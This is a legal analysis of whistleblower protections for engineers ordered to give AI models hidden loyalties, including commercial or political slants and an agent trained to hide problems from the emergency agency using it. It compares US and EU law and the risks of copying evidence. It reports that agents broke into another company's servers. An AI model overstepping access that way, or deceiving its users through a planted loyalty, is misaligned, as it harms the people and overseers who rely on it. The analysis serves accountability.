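An email from the chief executive giving the order leaves almost no doubt about the facts. There is also little legal doubt about the commercial order. But an engineer with a signed instruction to favour a political candidate could still be unable to show that following it was illegal. The reasoning in *Contreras* would probably protect that engineer in California, though Sarbanes-Oxley would do so only if the company had misled investors about its neutrality.

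The table gives the likely outcome for the commercial order, on the same assumptions about what the company has promised.

| Law | Biased outputs only | Unexplained training data | Change traced to the chief executive's staff | Written order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, broken framework promise | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, if staff left the change out of the log |
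| New York, section 740 | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Only if the suspicion proves right | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Disinterested-observer test | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Yes |

While an engineer waits for stronger evidence, the company may release the model, and searching files outside the engineer's own work carries legal risks. An engineer who reports early can reduce the danger by separating what they saw from what they infer. For example, "Three thousand examples entered the training set on this date without a log entry" would still be true if a careless supplier were responsible. The report should also explain which law the conduct may break and why. Attaullah Baig lost the first round of his case against Meta partly because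 he hadn't made that connection clearly enough.

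## Reporting outside the company when its leaders gave the order

Most whistleblower statutes list who can receive a protected report, and a report to anyone else is usually unprotected, however accurate it is. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by AIWI, three-quarters of the people who won SEC awards had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation. Reporting internally first is sensible when a manager has broken rules that the leadership wants kept, but when the chief executive gave the order, an internal report may alert the person it accuses.

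| Law | Must the employee tell the company first? | Are reports to members of Congress protected? | Are reports to the press protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Unclear | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | Testimony to an inquiry probably is; a private letter may not be | No |
| New York, section 740 | Usually, with five exceptions | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | No | Yes | No |
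| Dodd-Frank | No | No, only reports to the SEC | No |
| S. 1792, if enacted | No | Yes | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | Not applicable | Yes, under conditions |

### Officials and members of Congress

SB 53 lets a covered employee report directly to California's attorney general, including through the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report under the state's Public Records Act. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the lack of any confidentiality requirement for these reports. The older statute that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during their initial review.

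The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but it isn't on SB 53's list. The act therefore doesn't protect an employee who warns that office about a catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee who reports a broken law to the office, because the office is a government agency.

The act also protects reports to "a federal authority", which the California Legislature didn't define. The FTC and the Justice Department clearly qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase is broad but may exclude members of Congress, and other parts of the act support that doubt. A developer that discovers an imminent danger must tell "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency", which suggests a body that can act on the information. The act uses the wider phrase "the federal government" when it lists who may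 receive reports from the attorney general. But courts must construe the act liberally, and a congressional committee looks more like an authority than one member's office does, because it can issue subpoenas.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents and it refused to tell them, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026). An OpenAI employee who privately answered those members couldn't have been sure of SB 53's protection. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, so answering a committee's questions is safer than sending one member an unprompted message.

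The U.S. Senate bill S. 1792 would remove the doubt by listing "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" alongside regulators, law enforcement and supervisors. Sarbanes-Oxley already protects reports of fraud to the same people. Someone reporting an order to slant a model politically could then go to a member of the party the slant hurts, who would be keen to investigate but also tempted to exaggerate.

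Dodd-Frank has the shortest list of eligible recipients, because under *Digital Realty* only a report to the SEC counts. Since 2020 the SEC's rules have also required whistleblowers to report in writing before the employer retaliates.

### New York's duty to tell the employer

New York's section 740 protects reports to any public body, including Congress and its members. But the worker must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The statute drops this requirement in five situations:

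- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- The activity could endanger a child's welfare.
- The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm.
- The worker reasonably believes that it would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence.
- The worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem.

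The last exception fits all three orders well, since a chief executive who gave an order knows about it. The company could argue that the general counsel or another senior manager didn't know and would have stopped it. The engineer could then rely on the exception for evidence, because someone with the right access can delete a set of training examples in minutes.

The rule is harder on someone who has noticed skewed results but doesn't know the cause. They can't say that leadership already knows, and they have little reason to expect a cover-up, so they would normally have to tell a supervisor first. That supervisor might be the person who arranged the skew.

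### SB 53's internal channel when the accused controls the board

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the exception doesn't forbid anyone to do so. The person who runs the channel could still tell an accused chief executive about the report.

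The exception also applies only if the employee makes an accusation. If an engineer reports only that 3,000 training examples entered the data without a log entry, the engineer has accused nobody, and the company must share the report with its officers, including the chief executive who gave the order. The engineer could avoid this by adding that an officer may be responsible and explaining why.

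The remaining directors then have to act. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. Even a board with formal power over the chief executive may be unable to use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors revolted. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave the board.

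The channel may still be worth using for the control order, which could harm the company as well as its customers. Directors who didn't know about that order would have good reason to stop it. They might be less troubled by the commercial order, which makes the company money.

Reporting anonymously makes it harder to prove retaliation. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company can say that it never knew who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the reporter, and that they can probably do so if only a few people have access to the channel.

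### What company policies promise

SB 53 requires the internal reporting process to be "reasonable" and leaves most details to the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed staff to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an Integrity Line that takes anonymous reports. OpenAI also tells staff they may go to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general.

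OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers good-faith concerns about possible misconduct by the company's staff or third parties it works with. It defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and employers often describe a disputed dismissal in those terms. Twitter cited poor performance when it dismissed Zatko, as the paint manufacturer did when it dismissed Lawson.

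The most important thing about a complaint against the chief executive is who reads it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Company lawyers represent the company, not the person reporting or the chief executive personally, and their professional rules generally require them to take serious illegality by an executive to the board if necessary. A general counsel may still hesitate to do so if the chief executive can dismiss them.

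Anthropic addressed a similar conflict in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. Staff could anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that executive to members of the board. It didn't mention complaints about other leaders in that promise.

Outsiders have had few policies to compare. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI's employees (*Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025). The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025) reports that OpenAI linked to a public policy, Anthropic said it had one it didn't publish, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers and marks only OpenAI's policy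 as public. None of the six published outcomes, so outsiders couldn't tell what had happened to people who complained.

Transformer reported that Anthropic was planning to release its policy. The Information reported that some companies supported AIWI's work, but that one unnamed company responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

Publishing a policy doesn't make it binding. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, because most American technology workers have contracts that let employers dismiss them at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If most people report internally first, as the SEC's award winners did, they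 will account for most retaliation cases even if the risk is no higher.

A Californian developer can make its policy enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53, which must describe its internal governance practices. Breaking the policy would then violate the act, and any employee could report the violation to the attorney general.

### Telling an outside evaluator

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom link their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Tomek Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Turner, Scorah and Koch quote Mikita Balesni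 as saying that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, says she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

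Even if Korbak's account is right, he may have trouble finding a statute that protects what he told METR. METR is a private evaluator, not a public authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to fix the problem, so it isn't among the recipients listed in SB 53, section 1102.5 or S. 1792. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with independent evaluators. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", but that doesn't give a dismissed employee grounds to sue.

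This gap matters because an evaluator with access to a model's weights might be able to confirm a hidden loyalty. Legislators could let employees report to any evaluator their employer has appointed. The EU directive already comes close, because it lets a company choose an outside body to run its internal reporting channel.

### When an employee may go public

None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who goes straight to a journalist, and Haugen's work with the *Wall Street Journal* had no clear protection either. Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees make disclosures directly to the public. That is broadly true for company employees, but federal employees have had such protection for decades. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling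 a reporter about plans to cut marshals from some long-distance flights.

Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to protect an employee's public disclosure if the employee has already reported and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger to the public is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that "internal or external channels would be futile" or would lead to retaliation or concealment. Classified information would stay excluded.

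Their last condition needs tighter wording. Under any of the three orders, the engineer could easily show that internal reporting was futile. The "or", read literally, would then let the engineer call a newspaper without first going to the attorney general. Congress would be more likely to accept a version that required both channels to be futile.

The EU directive already works this way. Article 10 lets people report to a public authority directly or after reporting internally. Governments must encourage internal reporting where it would work and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but people who skip it are still protected.

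Article 15 protects people who go public in three situations. In the first, they have reported to an authority, and it hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough, but the article requires a report to an authority. In the second, they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as irreversible damage. In the third, they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

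A reporter needs grounds for suspecting collusion. Frequent meetings between the chief executive and ministers wouldn't be enough, but a message showing that an official had warned the company about an earlier report probably would be. The suspicion could become more reasonable over time if the party the order favoured won and put a campaign aide in charge of the national AI regulator. Even then, the company would ask why the engineer hadn't gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which that party doesn't control.

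With the control order, the authority itself might use the disloyal model, for example to sort incoming reports. If the model marked the engineer's report as spam, the officials would be innocent, so this wouldn't be "collusion". But the article's examples aren't exhaustive, and a report that no human reads has a low prospect of success. A court would probably still expect the engineer to phone the authority first.

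### The control order in San Francisco and Dublin

Suppose the chief executive tells an engineer in San Francisco to train an agent to play down problems at the chief executive's chemical plant. A state emergency agency has bought the agent, and the company has told customers that the agent follows their instructions.

Under section 1102.5, the engineer can report the deception to the chief executive in person, to the attorney general, or to both, without waiting for the company's answer. If the company also left the training run out of a log it had promised in its framework to keep, SB 53's rules on violations apply too. A letter to a member of Congress is less safe unless the company is publicly listed and the letter describes fraud, because Sarbanes-Oxley then covers it.

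Protection does not cover telling METR or a journalist, even if the attorney general has done nothing for a year, because California has no rule that lets employees go public after a set time. The earlier reports stay protected, but the company can say that it dismissed the engineer for the outside disclosure. It would still have to prove that, which is easier if its confidentiality rules forbid such disclosures and it has dismissed others for breaking them.

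Several AI developers run their European business from Dublin, so a colleague there might receive the same order. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to health and safety and failures to comply with almost any legal obligation, so it doesn't matter whether Ireland has added the AI Act to a list of covered laws. An employer with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, which the colleague may use or skip. The impartial person in charge of it must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

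Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025 that Ireland had not yet chosen an authority to receive reports about AI, but the Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts reports from workers. The colleague could instead use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, because the directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority. Under Irish law, a worker who reports externally must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Someone who heard the order can easily meet that standard, but someone who has seen only skewed results may be safer starting with the internal channel, where the worker need only reasonably believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing.

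If the authority takes no appropriate action within its deadline, the colleague can go to the press and keep the directive's protection. If the emergency agency is already using the agent and a leak could happen any day, the colleague has a good argument for going to the press immediately. Before the agent is in use, that argument is much weaker because the AI Office would still have time to step in. A colleague who called a newspaper in the first week would then have to show why the AI Office was unlikely to act effectively. Fear that the company would delete the training data might be enough, but the company would reply that the AI Office can order it to keep the data.

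## Trade secrets and taking evidence

An engineer who expects the company to delete the training data may want to copy it before telling anyone. Whistleblower statutes protect the copying much less than the report, because most of them cover passing on information and don't mention how the person got it.

### What would prove a hidden loyalty

The clearest proof of the commercial order would be a message in which the chief executive gives it, but that wouldn't show that anyone carried it out. For that, an investigator would want the slanted training examples and the settings of the model's reward signal, along with change logs showing who altered them and when. Internal test results might show that the company knew the model had begun to favour the partner.

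Nearly all of this is probably a trade secret. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California quotes the state's definition, which covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Rivals would pay to learn how a leading developer selects its training data and rewards its model, and developers guard both closely.

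It is harder to say whether the chief executive's message is a trade secret. The company could argue that an instruction to favour a partner is valuable only while it stays secret, but a judge may not want to protect a plan to deceive customers. Even if the message isn't a trade secret, that would help the engineer little, because confidentiality agreements usually cover anything the company hasn't made public.

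### The federal immunity for confidential reports

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, also created an immunity for people who report lawbreaking. Under section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code, *Exceptions to prohibitions*, an individual isn't liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

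Because the disclosure must be made in confidence, the engineer can send training examples to the FTC but can't attach them to an open letter. The engineer can also send them to California's attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't require that office to keep reports confidential, so the engineer should mark the examples as trade secrets and ask for confidential treatment.

The official must belong to a federal, state or local government. That plausibly includes a member of Congress, although SB 53's phrase "a federal authority" may not. It doesn't appear to include the EU's AI Office, so an engineer in San Francisco who uploaded training examples to the office's whistleblower tool would risk a trade-secret claim in the US. The engineer can safely show the examples to a lawyer and ask whether the order breaks any law before deciding to report it.

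A company would probably first dispute that the reporter met the "solely" requirement. Many whistleblower laws ignore a reporter's motive, but this immunity depends on it. An engineer who also kept the examples to use in a new job, or to bargain for better severance, would have a second purpose.

The requirement of a "suspected" violation is more generous, since the section doesn't say the suspicion must be reasonable. The evaluator could show a lawyer confidential test results that were merely skewed, although section 1102.5 probably wouldn't protect a report based on them. The immunity covers any individual, including an evaluator who works for a testing firm, but the firm itself isn't an individual and may not have the same protection.

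If a contract with an employee, contractor or consultant covers confidential information, the employer must mention the immunity in it or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. According to the U.S. Code, an employer that fails to do this can't recover from that person legal fees or exemplary damages, which punish deliberate theft. Someone who sues over retaliation may also use the secrets in court if they file any documents containing them under seal.

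### Lawful dangers and the press

Someone who warns of a danger that involves no violation of law has no immunity under section 1833(b). SB 53 forbids developers from firing a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic risk, but if the report contained secret test results, the company could still try a trade-secret claim. The employee would answer that SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so the report broke no duty of secrecy. That is a good argument, but no court appears to have tested it against a federal trade-secret claim.

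The political order is a borderline case. An engineer who suspects that it illegally deceives subscribers has immunity for reporting it, and should state that suspicion in the report. Reporting it only as undemocratic gives no immunity. Congress could fix this by extending section 1833(b) to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Gitau and colleagues don't include this change among their proposed amendments to S. 1792.

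The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists either. The section allows disclosure to an official "indirectly", and the engineer might argue that a newspaper story eventually reaches officials. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar reading of Sarbanes-Oxley as "boundless" after Boeing employees had given information to a Seattle newspaper.

The immunity blocks only trade-secret claims, so the company can still sue for breach of contract or for conversion, which means taking someone else's property.

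### How judges treat copied documents

The immunity also does little at the start of a lawsuit. Security cameras recorded Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum, carrying boxes of documents out of its offices after hours on several occasions, according to Orrick's *DTSA Immunity* (2017). He didn't deny it. His lawyer said the documents might be relevant to government inquiries into Unum's business and that Loftus took them to prevent their destruction, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017).

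In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's claim. The National Law Review's *First Circuit Court Clarifies Immunity Defense Burden Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that the immunity is a defence, and the record didn't yet contain the facts to support or reject it. Lexis Legal News (2016) reported that the judge also ordered Loftus to return the documents and destroy his copies.

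The CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the immunity plainly applied. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have won if he had filed an answer setting out his own facts, because without one the judge could consider only Unum's allegations. Foley is probably right, but an employee would still have to hire a lawyer and defend a lawsuit before the immunity protected them. In a later case, *Argos v. Young*, an employee had given documents to his lawyer, who used them to bring a whistleblower suit. According to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense*, the court still refused to dismiss the company's claim, because the company alleged that much of the material was unrelated to that suit.

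The quantity and relevance of the documents also decided *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso accused her employer of cheating the government. Before leaving, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, tens of thousands of pages, after looking only at the file names. The Ninth Circuit held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement and upheld an award of legal fees to the company, according to Midpage's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4*. The court left open whether whistleblowers should have any exception to such agreements, but said that anyone claiming one must show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary".

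Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, chose his documents more carefully. He reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and the bank's main regulator in 2015, and copied files that he said related to his allegations. He also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers, for safekeeping. The bank sued him for breach of contract, among other claims.

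In 2017 the judge, Cynthia Bashant, held that BofI couldn't enforce the agreement against Erhart for what he had told the government. She left a jury to decide whether copying the files had been reasonably necessary. She ruled that even the email to his mother could be justified if he reasonably feared that the bank would destroy the information. She did not extend this protection to anything he might have given the press.

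The jury rejected all six of the bank's claims and awarded Erhart $1.5 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023). The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in February 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025), nearly ten years after the bank dismissed him.

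Erhart's files included tax and bank records of the chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, who sued Erhart separately. A jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502, and the trial judge added about $1.3 million in legal fees. In *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed the whole judgment because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, for example by defining theft without requiring intent to steal. The court also found no apparent basis in California law for requiring whistleblowers to show they feared the documents would otherwise disappear. A chief executive who had given one of the three orders could try similar claims over private messages, and even a weak claim could be ruinous to defend.

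Judges also look at how an employee got the documents and whom they showed them to. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), an employee had searched his supervisor's office, copied a confidential list that ranked colleagues for layoff and shown it to one of them. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect him. By contrast, Erhart said he had opened every file in the course of his audits, and his mother had nothing to gain from the files he gave her.

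Under these rulings, the engineer who finds 3,000 unexplained training examples is in a fairly good position if they copy only those and give them to a lawyer or a regulator. At 500 words each, the examples would total about ten megabytes, roughly a thousandth of what Cafasso took, and all of them would concern the partner. If the engineer copied the whole folder to save time, including its 200,000 ordinary examples, they would lose much of that advantage.

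### Computer access and secret recordings

Even a small, relevant copy can be illegal if the engineer had no right to open the file. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who exceed their authorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the act, because his job gave him access to the database. Liability depends on whether the person entered files or folders that were off limits to them, not on why they looked.

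An engineer who opens the training data they work on therefore doesn't break this law, whatever the company's policy says about permitted purposes. Using a colleague's login to read the chief of staff's folder probably breaks it. The Court left open whether a written rule alone, without a technical barrier, can put a folder off limits, so it is safer for the engineer to stay out of folders that company policy forbids them to open.

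California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, is stricter about copying. It applies to anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". Being allowed to open a file at work doesn't give an employee permission to send it home. The section has an exception for acts within the scope of someone's job, and Erhart's jury rejected the bank's claims under both this law and the federal computer crime law. The federal trade-secret immunity wouldn't protect against claims under either law, because it expressly doesn't excuse unlawful access.

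If the chief executive gives the order aloud, the engineer could commit a crime by recording it. California prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and the exceptions, such as gathering evidence of bribery or extortion, probably don't cover a plan to mislead shoppers. A dated note written the same day is much safer, though less persuasive.

### European rules on taking documents

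Article 21 of the EU whistleblower directive covers how a person obtained the evidence as well as how they passed it on. Someone who makes a protected report isn't liable for acquiring or opening the information unless doing so was a separate crime. According to the preamble, this covers employees who copy documents or remove them from the premises in breach of their contracts, and those who read files they don't normally use. National criminal law still governs hacking and trespass.

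Disclosing the information doesn't break any duty of secrecy either, if the person had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The same rule covers public disclosures that meet the directive's conditions for going to the press. An engineer in Dublin who sent the AI Office the 3,000 examples would be much safer than one in San Francisco, but would have trouble explaining why the other 200,000 were necessary.

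Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct can include lawful acts, so this exception might cover the political order even if it broke no law. The exception doesn't limit who may receive the information. But it only defeats the trade-secret claim and doesn't stop the company from dismissing the engineer.

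### Agreements that keep AI staff quiet

Many employees have signed agreements that seem to forbid any report, so they never get as far as choosing which files to copy. Confidentiality agreements cover secrets, while non-disparagement agreements cover criticism, even when it is based on public facts. A former engineer bound by a non-disparagement agreement couldn't safely say that a chatbot recommends one hotel chain too often, although any user could check.

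In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their equity, and that the agreement barred them from saying it existed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known the company's terms allowed it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it wouldn't cancel their equity and released most of them from the agreement.

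The next month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali et al.). In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

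California law limits these agreements. Since 2022 an employer in the state generally can't use a severance agreement to stop someone from discussing workplace conduct that is unlawful or that they reasonably believe is unlawful. The commercial order might qualify, since staff would carry it out at work, but the usual examples are harassment and discrimination. Employees can also challenge a confidentiality agreement before anyone enforces it. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a state appeal court let three current and former Google employees argue that their agreement was unlawfully broad, according to JD Supra.

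Developers can still rely on ordinary confidentiality rules, as OpenAI did when it dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

### Trade-secret cases against AI staff

AI developers do have reason to worry about theft. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge soon issued a temporary order barring him from working on generative AI there. The next month Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued a former employee, Eugene Ling, and his new employer, Mercor, over more than 100 documents about its customers. Ling said he had never used them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about the company's AI computing systems.

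None of the three appears to have claimed to be a whistleblower. But an engineer who copied training examples to a personal account to show a regulator would leave much the same evidence as one who took them to a rival. The company could plausibly tell a judge that it needed an urgent order, and it might learn the engineer's identity that way. The engineer would have a stronger defense if a lawyer already held the copy, because the date and recipient of that transfer would support the claim that the engineer copied the examples solely to report a violation.

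### Telling an authority where the evidence is

The engineer would be safer still copying nothing and telling the authority what to ask for. The engineer could give the name of the training run, the location and date of the 3,000 examples, the account that uploaded them and the people who heard the order. Such a report may contain trade secrets, but section 1833(b) protects the engineer if they make it in confidence to an American official and suspect a violation. The company couldn't claim that the engineer had taken its documents or copied its data.

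Leaving the documents behind has drawbacks. The SEC received more than 3,200 tips through its whistleblower programme in the 2013 fiscal year, and a tip with documents is easier to check and more likely to get attention. The company might also destroy the files before investigators see them. Bashant's ruling mentioned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which shredded two tons of documents shortly before the SEC began investigating Enron. Congress responded by making it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records with the aim of obstructing a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun. Staff told to delete files therefore have a strong reason to refuse.

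An engineer could also record each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the company later gave investigators an edited version, its hash wouldn't match the one the engineer recorded. The hash wouldn't help if the company had deleted the file.

Taking the model's weights would be the hardest act to defend. One argument for taking them is that they contain the loyalty itself and the company could retrain them. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about ninety times what Cafasso copied. Nearly all of that data would have nothing to do with the partner or the candidate, and none of it would show who gave the order.

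Few engineers can download the weights freely, so most would have to get around access controls to copy them, which could break both computer-access laws. If the copy leaked, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without the company's safeguards, including people who wanted help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The engineer would find it very hard to show that copying the weights was reasonably necessary, because a regulator could demand access to them instead. Europe's Article 21 probably wouldn't protect the engineer from prosecution either, since breaking into the company's storage system would be a separate crime.
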